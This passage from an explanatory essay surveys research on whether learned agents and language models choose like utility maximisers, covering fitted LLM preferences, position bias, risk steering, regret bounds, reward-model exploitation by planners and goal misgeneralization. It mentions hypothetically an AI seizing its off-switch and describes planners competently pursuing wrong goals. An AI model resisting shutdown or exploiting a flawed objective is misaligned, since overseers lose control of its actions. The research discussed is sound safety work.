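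Kuo and colleagues trained networks on the moving tiger task, where listening was right 70 percent of the time, then tested them at 80 percent without further training. The predictive networks averaged −15.9 points, which was near the optimum, and the standard networks averaged −25.6. Part of the gap may come from how well each kind had learned the original task. In the game with the informative arm, the researchers placed the best arm only among the first five during initial training, then moved it to the next five. Both kinds of network needed more training after the move, but the predictive networks adapted faster.

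A network that fails in an unfamiliar game may still be coherent. It may be making the choices that were best in the games it trained on, like the walker who left her umbrella at home because she wrongly believed rain was unlikely. We also can't tell from scores in familiar games whether a network would still pursue points if they no longer came with something that had always accompanied them.

Meta-learning can also produce agents that do not maximise expected points. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents maximise only the average score and treat unknown odds as if they were known. People often avoid unknown odds. In the two-pull game, someone who does so might stick to the known arm, even though the chance of ending with nothing is one in four under either policy. The researchers changed the training procedure and obtained agents that were sensitive to risk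 and to unknown odds. Reward-based training can therefore produce different attitudes to uncertainty, depending on what the designers reward and how.

### World-models in general agents

A simple rule is enough for the two-pull game because the game has only one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent needs more than this to achieve a wide enough range of goals. Its choices must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. They define a world model as the probability of each possible next state after each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.

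The proof describes a way of extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot has a lever that works with probability *P*, and an observer wants to know *P*. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the red button, after which the lever must work at most 30 times in 100 tries
- press the blue button, after which the lever must work more than 30 times in 100 tries.

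A capable robot will press the button that gives it the better chance. The observer repeats the test with other numbers in place of 30 and notes where the robot's choice changes. If it changes at about 30, *P* is about 0.3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's similar method measures utilities by finding the gamble at which an agent is indifferent.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

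√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it only has to achieve goals immediately after its first action.

The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, though the test environment was very small.

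*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. This extension requires the failure rate δ to be below one half, because if an agent chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, its choices would reveal nothing about the lever.

Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. Suppose an optimal robot can bet either that the lever will work once or that it will fail several times in a row. If the lever works with probability *P* = 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, so the robot bets on the failures. Four in a row have a probability of only 0.240, so it bets on the lever working. An observer can work out from these two choices alone that *P* is between 0.276 and 0.318.

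An odd consequence of the extension is that even an agent that can't observe its surroundings counts as having a model of them. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can achieve the goals in his proof by moving at random for as long as necessary, provided it first picks the likelier of the two alternatives, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. He adds that the result might fail if the agent had limited time.

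Richens and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, not that its preferences are coherent, so they needn't satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It covers the probabilities in the expected utility formula but not the utilities, because somebody else supplies each goal. A robot could pass every test with the lever and have no preference among the goals.

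## Do language models choose like utility maximisers?

Developers train a language model, which is a large neural network, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. They don't write a utility function into the model, and neither stage requires its choices to fit one scale, so any coherence in them is learned rationality. Researchers can ask a language model directly which of two outcomes it prefers. Here, "prefers" means only that the model picks one outcome more often than the other.

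### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models could choose rationally in a few small tasks, such as dividing a budget. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences between very different outcomes were also consistent. Their 500 scenarios range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two scenarios at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with one letter. They usually asked each question ten times, then swapped the two scenarios and asked again. They used 23 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many versions of Llama and Qwen.

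A model often gives different answers to the same question, so the researchers treat the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or 84 percent, so the model should pick *x* in about 17 of 20 answers. A program finds the means and variances that best match the collected answers. The researchers then check how well these utilities predict choices between pairs that they left out.

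The predictions became more accurate as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that served as the measure of capability. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle, compared with an expected 25 percent if each choice were a coin toss. But three scenarios drawn at random, such as a kayak, a cut in global poverty and an asteroid, are usually far apart in value, so even a model whose choices only roughly matched what people care about would rarely produce a cycle.

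The researchers tested expected utility separately, with lotteries. Suppose the fitted utility of receiving $100 is 1 and that of receiving $0 is −1. An even chance of either should then have a utility of 0, which the researchers can check by comparing the lottery with other outcomes and fitting a utility to it too. The average gap between the expected and fitted utilities was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the question didn't state the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. For lotteries with unstated odds, the correlation between a model's MMLU score and the size of the gap was about −0.68. However, the more capable models also tended to be larger and to have had different training, so the correlation doesn't show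 which of these narrowed the gap.

The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, to test whether models follow these utilities when they aren't given two options to choose between. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but up to 40 percent of the answers were not the model's favourite. The measure doesn't distinguish the second-best painting from the worst, so it doesn't show how much utility was lost in those answers.

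Newer models give similar results. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the same method on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the left-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and topic. No published test of this kind seems to cover the flagship models released since June 2026.

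### Discounting the future

More capable models did not resemble the textbook utility maximiser more closely in every respect. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern also common in people, which values a sum *n* months away at the sum divided by (1 + *kn*), where *k* is a constant. More capable models fitted this pattern better.

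Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its mind just because time passes. Suppose *k* is 0.1. An offer of $1,150 in two months is worth 1,150 / 1.2 ≈ $958, so the agent takes $1,000 now instead. If both payments are two years further away, the smaller is worth 1,000 / 3.4 ≈ $294 and the larger 1,150 / 3.6 ≈ $319, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger. Two years later, when the $1,000 is available immediately, it prefers the $1,000 again. An exponential discounter, which multiplies a sum by the same fraction for every month of delay, never reverses its choice like this. The experiment didn't show a reversal directly, because one of the two payments was always immediate.

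### Why every one-letter answer fits a utility model

There is a sense in which a language model's choice between A and B always maximises utility. Before it writes anything, the network gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit. The program then picks a token at random with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the token's logit, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is a setting called the temperature. If A has a logit of 2, B has a logit of 1 and everything else is negligible, the model picks A 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5.

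*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this rule is exactly a random utility model, the kind economists have used since the 1970s to describe people's choices, with logits in place of utilities. The program would produce the same probabilities if it drew a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each logit, multiplied it by the temperature, added it to the logit, and picked the highest total. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but anyone can read the logits of a model whose developers have published its weights.

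The proof holds for any logits, so it doesn't show that the model is rational. Suppose a network always gives A a logit of 5 and B a logit of 0, regardless of what the options are. It picks A 99.3 percent of the time and still fits the formula perfectly. Its "utilities" are attached to letters in a particular prompt, and nothing in the formula makes the logit for a portfolio labelled A in one question match the logit for the same portfolio labelled B in another. A network could therefore prefer X to Y in one prompt, Y to Z in a second and Z to X in a third while fitting the formula every time. Like the utility function that Shah constructed for the twitching robot, the formula rules nothing out unless we require the utilities to stay the same across questions.

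### What changes a model's choice of portfolio

Buchanan and Foster tested this requirement on twelve models that were available in June 2026. Seven had published weights, including Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 70B, and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They had to answer with one token, without reasoning first. A perfect score in each of these tests is 1.

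| What the test varied | What a consistent chooser would do | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | Favour that portfolio | 1.000 for every model |
| Three portfolios in separate pairs | Avoid cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Both labels describe the same portfolio | Pick each label equally often | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| A third portfolio, worse than both others, joins the menu | Keep the same odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

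The models were therefore consistent about returns and risks but sensitive to features that shouldn't matter. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest on avoiding cycles. The last test concerns the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

The scores in the last row also partly reflect how decisive a model is. Gemma 4 had the lowest score and Llama 3.1 8B the highest, but Gemma's logits respond almost forty times as strongly to an extra percentage point of return. The irrelevant portfolio shifted Gemma's preferences by roughly the equivalent of 1.8 percentage points of expected return and Llama's by roughly 4.2, so Llama was less consistent by this measure.

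Picking A every time does no economic harm when A and B are identical, as Buchanan and Foster say, but position also affected choices between different portfolios. They showed the seven open models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 percent when the two portfolios were about equally good.

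A trader could try the money pump that worked on the learner with two values for one treatment. He would always put the portfolio he is offering first in the list and charge a small fee for each swap. The pump works only if the fee doesn't outweigh the effect of position.

### Is a position bias a sign of indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects more favourably. For example, when GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" whichever option is listed first. It always takes the money if the amount is $10,000, and always takes the car if the amount is $1,000. They suggest that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to pick a letter. They therefore average over both orders, which counts such answers as an even split. The fitted utilities then predict choices left out of the fitting much better.

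Averaging would help just as much if the order of the options always pushed the model towards the same position. Suppose the content favours the car by 0.5 logits and coming first adds 1. The model then favours whichever option comes first, by 1.5 logits if it is the car and by 0.5 if it is the money. Averaging over both orders recovers the 0.5-logit preference for the car, so the model isn't indifferent. But a user asks the question in only one order, and the answer may depend on which.

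The model might also have no preference, like Jane with her choice of careers. If it were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should take $3,100 over the car. If it still answered "A" at $3,100 and $3,500, it would have a gap in its preferences. Forced choices can hide such gaps, so they are only weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete.

### The effect of wording

Mazeika and colleagues also rephrased their questions, translated them into six other languages and changed the labels. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across all these versions. However, the correlation over hundreds of scenarios could stay high even if some close comparisons changed, and wording sometimes mattered a lot in the portfolio task.

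Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk by fitting

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is now the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a portfolio with a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, and another with 12 and 40. The second is better by 6 − 1,608β, so the fitted function for Qwen ranks it higher and the one for Ministral ranks it lower.

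Changing the prompt could make as much difference as changing the model. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 with the standard question, 0.0058 with a reworded one and 0.00015 when the same numbers came in a compact list. Its fitted function scores the safer portfolio 8.7 higher with the standard question, but the riskier one 5.8 higher with the compact list. Other models varied less. Gemma 4's β, for example, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. A researcher would therefore need to try more than one prompt to tell whether a model has a consistent attitude to risk.

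Similar problems arise when a program asks a language model how much a particular person would pay for things. If the model estimates that she would pay $30 for one lamp and $50 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to exchange the first for the second. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) developed statistical tests for such comparisons and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgements. These are estimates of somebody else's preferences, so they reveal little about the model's own, but a program that acts on them will act inconsistently too.

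### One ordering or several?

The bell-curve model treats a language model's inconsistent answers as random variation around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a language model often contains several rankings, each internally consistent. They tested seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.6 35B. For each of four topics, the models compared every pair from a set of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma.

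Several rankings can combine into a cycle, as the votes of Alice, Bob and Carol did on the company board. If a model answered each question from one of three rankings like theirs, chosen at random, then two thirds of the time it would pick A over B, and it would pick B over C and C over A equally often. GPT-OSS 20B produced a cycle like this when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

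To rule out random variation, Chawla and colleagues used a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The models violated this condition significantly more than a single ranking with evenly spread noise would allow, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

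This result doesn't refute the model of Mazeika and colleagues, which lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The model then predicts a preference for A over B 63 percent of the time, B over C 92 percent and A over C only 74 percent. This violates the condition even though the means give a single ranking. A true cycle like the one from GPT-OSS is stronger evidence against the bell-curve model, in which the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The two sets of results are also compatible, because a language model can break the stricter condition often without producing many cycles.

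Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings were needed to describe each model's answers. Gemma 4's answers needed only one for the moral dilemmas, the cities and the isotopes, but about three for the jokes. For the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers needed almost five, and people's answers needed about 2.6. The method became less reliable at five rankings in checks on artificial data, so the highest figures are uncertain.

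Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings come from the millions of people whose text the models learned from and the many who rated the models' answers. But OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings to compare city populations, a factual question, so some of the rankings may reflect different ways of guessing more than different values. Chawla and colleagues say they are describing behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism behind it.

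### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

If a fitted utility function is a real motive, it should affect more than a model's answers to questions about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman told models that their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation was entering a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Sometimes that outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking, and sometimes it was near the bottom. A panel of other language models then compared two pieces of writing, one for each kind of outcome, without knowing which was which.

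The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred outcome did not reliably lead to better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models weren't already doing their best, because their work improved when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well. That work won 76.8 percent of the comparisons against work done without this encouragement, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, and the resulting work won 61.2 percent of the comparisons.

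These results are hard to reconcile with a model that maximises its fitted utilities and believes what it reads. If effort did not lower the model's utility, it should have done its best for any outcome it valued, and the encouragement should have made no difference. If effort did lower its utility, it should have worked harder for a better prize. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have learned to do what the user asks regardless of prizes. A model that had learned this could still have coherent preferences, but they would be partly about how it does its job.

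The prize did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, of the kind developers train models to avoid, the work beat work with no prize in only 40.5 percent of comparisons, after the researchers had removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study from earlier in 2026 in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. So the fitted utilities may predict what a model recommends or refuses better than how hard it tries.

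It is even less clear how these utilities relate to what an agent does over hours of work. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who asked their questions after long records of software engineering tasks and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. But the models were still answering questions about things like kayaks and asteroids, rather than making choices as part of the work. A better test would record the trade-offs an agent makes while working, such as how often it risks breaking a program to save time, and compare the first hour with the tenth.

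### Where a model represents its attitude to risk

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for preferences inside the network. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open model now several generations old, and proceeded in four steps.

1. The model chose between two gambles, each offering some chance of $0, $50 and $100. The researchers kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random one, and repeated this for 3,000 choices. Gambles that the model liked came up more often, so their frequencies gave a map of its preferences.
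2. They asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded the activations in each layer of the network.
3. They used a statistical method to find the combination of activations that best predicted the map.
4. They added this combination to the activations while the model made new choices, or subtracted it.

Adding this combination made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The effect on choices was strongest at layer 39, close to the output. The combination also changed how risky the model rated activities such as bungee jumping, but that effect was strongest at layer 8. The network may therefore assess risks in early layers and choose in late ones.

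The order of the options may have skewed the evidence about choices. In Zhu and colleagues' sample question, option A is the gamble and option B is the sure sum. If all their test questions had this order, a change that only made the model more likely to answer A would have looked like a taste for risk. But this can't explain the changes in the ratings or in free text, where the model called stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense".

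Steering is better evidence than reading activations, because it shows that changing the activations changes the behaviour. But the network could represent how attractive a gamble is without calculating expected utility, and the map suggests that it doesn't calculate it. For an expected utility maximiser, moving one percentage point of probability from $0 to $50 is worth the same whatever the other probabilities are. That wasn't true of Gemma's map. The map also didn't match prospect theory, the best-known description of how people depart from expected utility. Zhu and colleagues compared the patterns by eye, so this result is rough.

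Buchanan and Foster tested the same model on portfolios, and their utility formula accounted for 91 percent of the variation in its logits. So the model can look much like an expected utility maximiser when the question gives a mean and a standard deviation, but unlike one when it gives a list of probabilities.

### Copied, trained or calculated?

A language model could choose consistently because it has absorbed the values and habits in human writing, because later training rewarded consistent answers, or because it calculates which option is best. Its behaviour in new situations should depend on which explanation is correct. A model that copies human writing should do worst where that writing offers little guidance, while one that calculates should cope as long as it gets the numbers right.

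Mazeika and colleagues favour the first explanation for their finding that more capable models have more similar utilities. They suggest that the similarity comes from overlapping training text. Their tests of means and ends also fit this explanation. Models valued situations such as working hard at a job roughly in proportion to the chance that they lead to something good, such as a promotion. This held for realistic chances but not for unrealistic ones, in which hard work made promotion less likely. We would expect this result if the models had learned from text how careers usually go, and it doesn't show that they could calculate with unfamiliar odds.

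Researchers could separate the effects of copying from those of later training by testing the same network before and after it learns to follow instructions. Mazeika, Zhou and Ackerman, and Zhu and their colleagues tested only models that had already had this training. Experiments show that additional training can change preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on new portfolios. They also penalised cycles and position bias during training. The model became almost indifferent between identical portfolios, but its score for avoiding cycles fell from 0.994 to 0.958, so even direct training didn't improve every kind of consistency.

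Mazeika and colleagues trained the same Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. On open questions, it named the outcome it ranked highest 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6 percent before training. Training on forced choices changed which outcomes the model ranked highest but did not make it follow its ranking more closely.

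A language model that calculates before choosing is the closest parallel to the learner that stops and does the sum. To test whether models do this, researchers can compare their immediate answers with their answers after written reasoning. Buchanan and Foster did this with four small models and found that reasoning increased the position bias. The table shows the bias as the extra expected return, in percentage points, that would affect a model's choice about as much as being listed first.

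| Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Qwen's change of direction may mean little, because even its immediate answers favoured the second position when the researchers used a different selection of portfolios. The other three models may have used reasoning to justify a choice that position had already influenced. None of the four is a large model, and a stronger one might calculate V for both portfolios and ignore their order. It would still need a value for β, which it cannot calculate unless the user has said how much risk she is willing to take.

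## What can be guaranteed about a maximiser that was learned?

Testers can find faults in a learned way of choosing, such as a bias towards whichever option comes first, but only in the situations they think to test. Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy hopes to prove in advance how well a learner will do. Researchers would first choose an objective on which only safe behaviour scores well, then prove that the learner's regret on that objective stays below a limit. Regret is one measure of how closely an agent approximates a utility maximiser, so such a proof would cover both rationality and safety.

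### Regret bounds

Regret is how far a learner's score falls short of the best policy's, and a regret bound is a proven upper limit on it. Suppose a machine has eight buttons, one of which always gives 1 point while the others give nothing. A learner that tries the buttons in turn and stays with the one that gives a point misses at most 7 points, whichever button it is. That is at most 0.007 points per press over 1,000 presses, and less over a million. In learning theory, an agent counts as having learned its environment if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps it has.

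A bound on expected regret can also limit the chance of an accident. Suppose that no run can score higher than the best policy, and that any run with an accident scores at least 100 points lower. If the expected regret is at most 7, the chance of an accident is at most 7 percent, because a higher chance would by itself push the expected regret above 7. This works only if the objective penalises every kind of accident.

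### Traps

Trying every action is a good plan only if no action does permanent harm. A trap is a state from which an agent can never again get close to the best average score. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a pair of environments with traps. In the first, action *a* brings 1 point per round, while action *b* leads to a state that brings 0 points forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Suppose a learner doesn't know which environment it is in and starts with *a* with probability *p*. Over 1,000 rounds, it expects to lose about 1,000 × (1 − *p*) points in the first environment and 1,000 × *p* in the second. At least one of these is 500 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a small regret in both.

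Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps or that the learner can restart after each attempt. Learners designed on these assumptions keep experimenting, so they eventually enter every trap they come across. The learner that gave up on good bets after a few losses needed to keep trying options that looked bad, but doing so in surgery would be disastrous.

Kosoy's solution lets the learner delegate decisions to an advisor, such as a person. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. It picks one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded, and otherwise it delegates. Assuming that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least some small chance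 of taking the best long-term action, Kosoy proves that regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, and the number of delegations roughly as the 1/4 power. With a horizon 10,000 times longer, the limit on total regret is 1,000 times higher, so the limit on the average loss per round falls to a tenth. The advisor has to make only about ten times as many decisions.

The bound also grows with the 3/2 power of the number of hypotheses, so it is much less reassuring when there are many. Going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 raises it more than a thousandfold, and all else equal, the horizon would have to be over a trillion times longer to offset that. Kosoy expects other bounds to be possible, including some that don't depend directly on the number of hypotheses.

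### Realizability

Kosoy's proof also requires the learner's hypotheses to include the truth, a condition called realizability. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays one point half the time, and the learner believes that the other pays one point either 20 or 60 percent of the time, when it really pays 45 percent of the time. Over many pulls, the second arm's payouts are much more likely under 60 percent than under 20, so the learner becomes almost certain of 60 and keeps pulling the worse arm. It loses 0.05 points per pull on average, and more evidence only makes it more confident. It would have found its mistake if 45 percent had been among its hypotheses.

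No real system can have the whole truth on its list of hypotheses, because the world contains the system and is more complicated than it. In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy adds that the problem is especially bad when agents interact. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Even when the truth is on the list and there are no traps, learning can be very slow. A learner guessing a password of 20 binary digits needs about half a million attempts on average, even though the rules of the game fit in a few lines.

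One response is to allow hypotheses that don't specify everything. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. A learner with the hypothesis "this arm pays between 30 and 60 percent of the time" would plan for 30 percent and choose the other arm. Kosoy has since analysed regret for a simple family of such learners, which are much more limited than a system that learns about the world in general.

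### Byrnes's objection

If someone proved a regret bound for a very capable AI, the bound would rule out many dangers indirectly. For example, if the AI would score badly by seizing control of its off-switch, and it provably scores well, then it won't seize the switch. Byrnes finds this argument suspiciously easy in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, though he rates his confidence in the whole post as "low".

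If a capable system has to build its world-model through planning and RL-on-thoughts, as he expects, faults in this process could give it the wrong goals before anyone has a bound to apply. Suppose that agents like de Blanc's, whose goal about atoms stopped making sense under quantum physics, keep pursuing the intended goal only if they have a component that translates it correctly into each new theory. Agents without the component score badly, so no good bound holds for them. To prove a good bound for agents with the component, a researcher would first have to prove that the component works, so the bound can't be what rules out the fault.

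Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure against every possible attack, given certain mathematical assumptions, without listing the attacks. She doesn't think this is too easy, since the proofs take a lot of work and still depend on unproven assumptions. She also uses the failures that worry Byrnes to check whether she has accidentally assumed a problem away. In her framework, a system with bad goals of its own would appear as a harmful hypothesis among those the learner considers.

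Byrnes also suspected Kosoy of assuming that future AI systems will work by updating probabilities on a list of hypotheses, which he thinks is too simple to reach human ability. She replied that she makes no strong claims about how the algorithms work. As Byrnes understands her, the Bayesian agent is a benchmark. Researchers can prove how well it does, and then how close a quite different algorithm comes. In a comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, she claims that for any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, there are some natural starting beliefs relative to which its average regret shrinks towards zero as the planning horizon grows. She thinks this is true of deep neural networks too, though researchers don't yet know which beliefs or how fast the regret shrinks.

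Mikulik and colleagues trained networks to play small games near-optimally, which supports the idea of a benchmark. But they measured performance only on games for which they had chosen the starting beliefs, and their result doesn't limit regret elsewhere. The cryptography analogy shows that a proof needn't list every fault, but not that it can ignore how the system thinks. Cryptographers design protocols to be easy to analyse, whereas a brain-like system learns its ways of thinking from experience. Byrnes would like theorems too, and disagrees with Kosoy mostly about what they would have to contain.

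### Planners that exploit their own utility function

A planner with a programmed search and a learned utility function will pick plans that the function overrates. Suppose it considers one ordinary plan, which the function correctly scores at 10, and some strange plans, which are all worthless. The function correctly gives 99 percent of the strange plans a score of 0, but gives the other 1 percent a score of 20.

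| Strange plans considered | Chance of choosing a worthless plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 20.0 | 0.0 |

A harder search is more likely to find one of the function's errors, even though the function itself gets no worse. The planner's estimate then rises while the true value falls. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes the same effect in planners that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. If the prediction errors are large, the plan that looks best is usually the one the planner overrates most. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that refining plans for up to 90 rounds in a simulated maze improved the model's own score much more than it improved the result when the plan was carried out.

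*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested on simulated robots how optimising a learned reward affects performance. The planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, generates 256 noisy variations of what that policy would do next, scores them with a learned reward model, and acts on a weighted average that favours the high scorers. To train the reward model for a drawer-opening task, one author compared 300 pairs of short clips. The model was right on 97 percent of the comparisons held back for testing. On its own, the imitating policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs. With a hard search, which gives nearly all the weight to the top scorers, the planner opened it in none of 20 runs, and the true score fell from 898 to 216. A hard search using the true reward instead raised the score to 1,090, so the failure came from errors in the learned reward.

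Testing the reward model in the usual way did little to reveal the problem, because the planner considers plans unlike those in the test. A model trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons got about 88 percent of the test pairs right, but for the plans the planner was considering, the correlation between its scores and their true values was only 0.07. A hard search didn't always do harm. On a task with a window, it did better than no search, and with 2,000 computer-generated comparisons it became safe on the drawer task too. All the tasks were simulated, and most results are averages over only ten runs.

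### Does the agent become incoherent?

Millidge thinks that a planner which searches too hard will act incoherently, because its plans will fit random errors in the learned function rather than a consistent alien goal. He concludes that the function's accuracy limits how much the agent can achieve. But his commenter's point about handwritten functions applies here too, since an agent can coherently maximise a mistaken function.

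Bakshi and Bose found behaviour that fits each view. With 500 computer-generated comparisons, a hard search moved the robot's arm to a corner of its workspace that was absent from the training data but that the reward model rated highly. The model's rating of the whole run rose as the true score fell, so the robot was successfully pursuing the wrong goal. With the human comparisons, the arm stopped about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and the rating of the whole run fell as the search got harder, so the robot did badly even by its own learned standard. The planner seems to have kept choosing plans that looked good, then replacing them before they produced results. Bakshi and Bose present these explanations as interpretations of the results. Either kind of failure could be harmful, and the first could be worse in a capable system, which would pursue the wrong goal competently.

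### Limiting the search

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a planner can guarantee. Suppose it picks at random from the *k* plans with the highest scores out of *N*. If σ is the standard deviation of the scoring errors across all *N* plans, then compared with picking any plan at random,

guaranteed gain = (apparent gain) − σ × √(N/k − 1)

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of 256 plans typically looks about 2.8 standard deviations better than average. If the errors have a standard deviation σ that is 0.5 times that of the scores, choosing this plan guarantees only 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2, so the planner could do much worse than by picking at random from all 256. The top 128 plans look only 0.8 better on average, but picking one of them at random guarantees an average gain of 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no method of choosing can guarantee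 a gain.

One of Kosoy's proposals also limits the search. The AI draws five courses of action from those a person might take and carries out the one it thinks best. If at most 1 percent of the person's own choices would lead to a trap, the AI has at most a 5 percent chance of choosing one that does, even if it badly misjudges which is best, whereas an unrestricted search could raise that chance to 100 percent.

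Such limits reduce performance. Bakshi and Bose set the strength of the search using 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, ranked by their true value. The robot then succeeded in every run on two tasks, but it scored only 86 to 94 percent of what it would have scored by imitating the demonstrations without any search. Someone who ranks the proposals may also share the mistakes that went into the reward model.

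### Goals that fail in new settings

A learner can go wrong without searching hard, if training gave it a goal that only happened to match the intended one. Two 2022 papers, one by Lauro Langosco and colleagues and the other by Rohin Shah and colleagues, described cases of this and called it goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco's group distinguished this from cases where the agent becomes less capable. The distinction matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal usually achieves more than a confused one.

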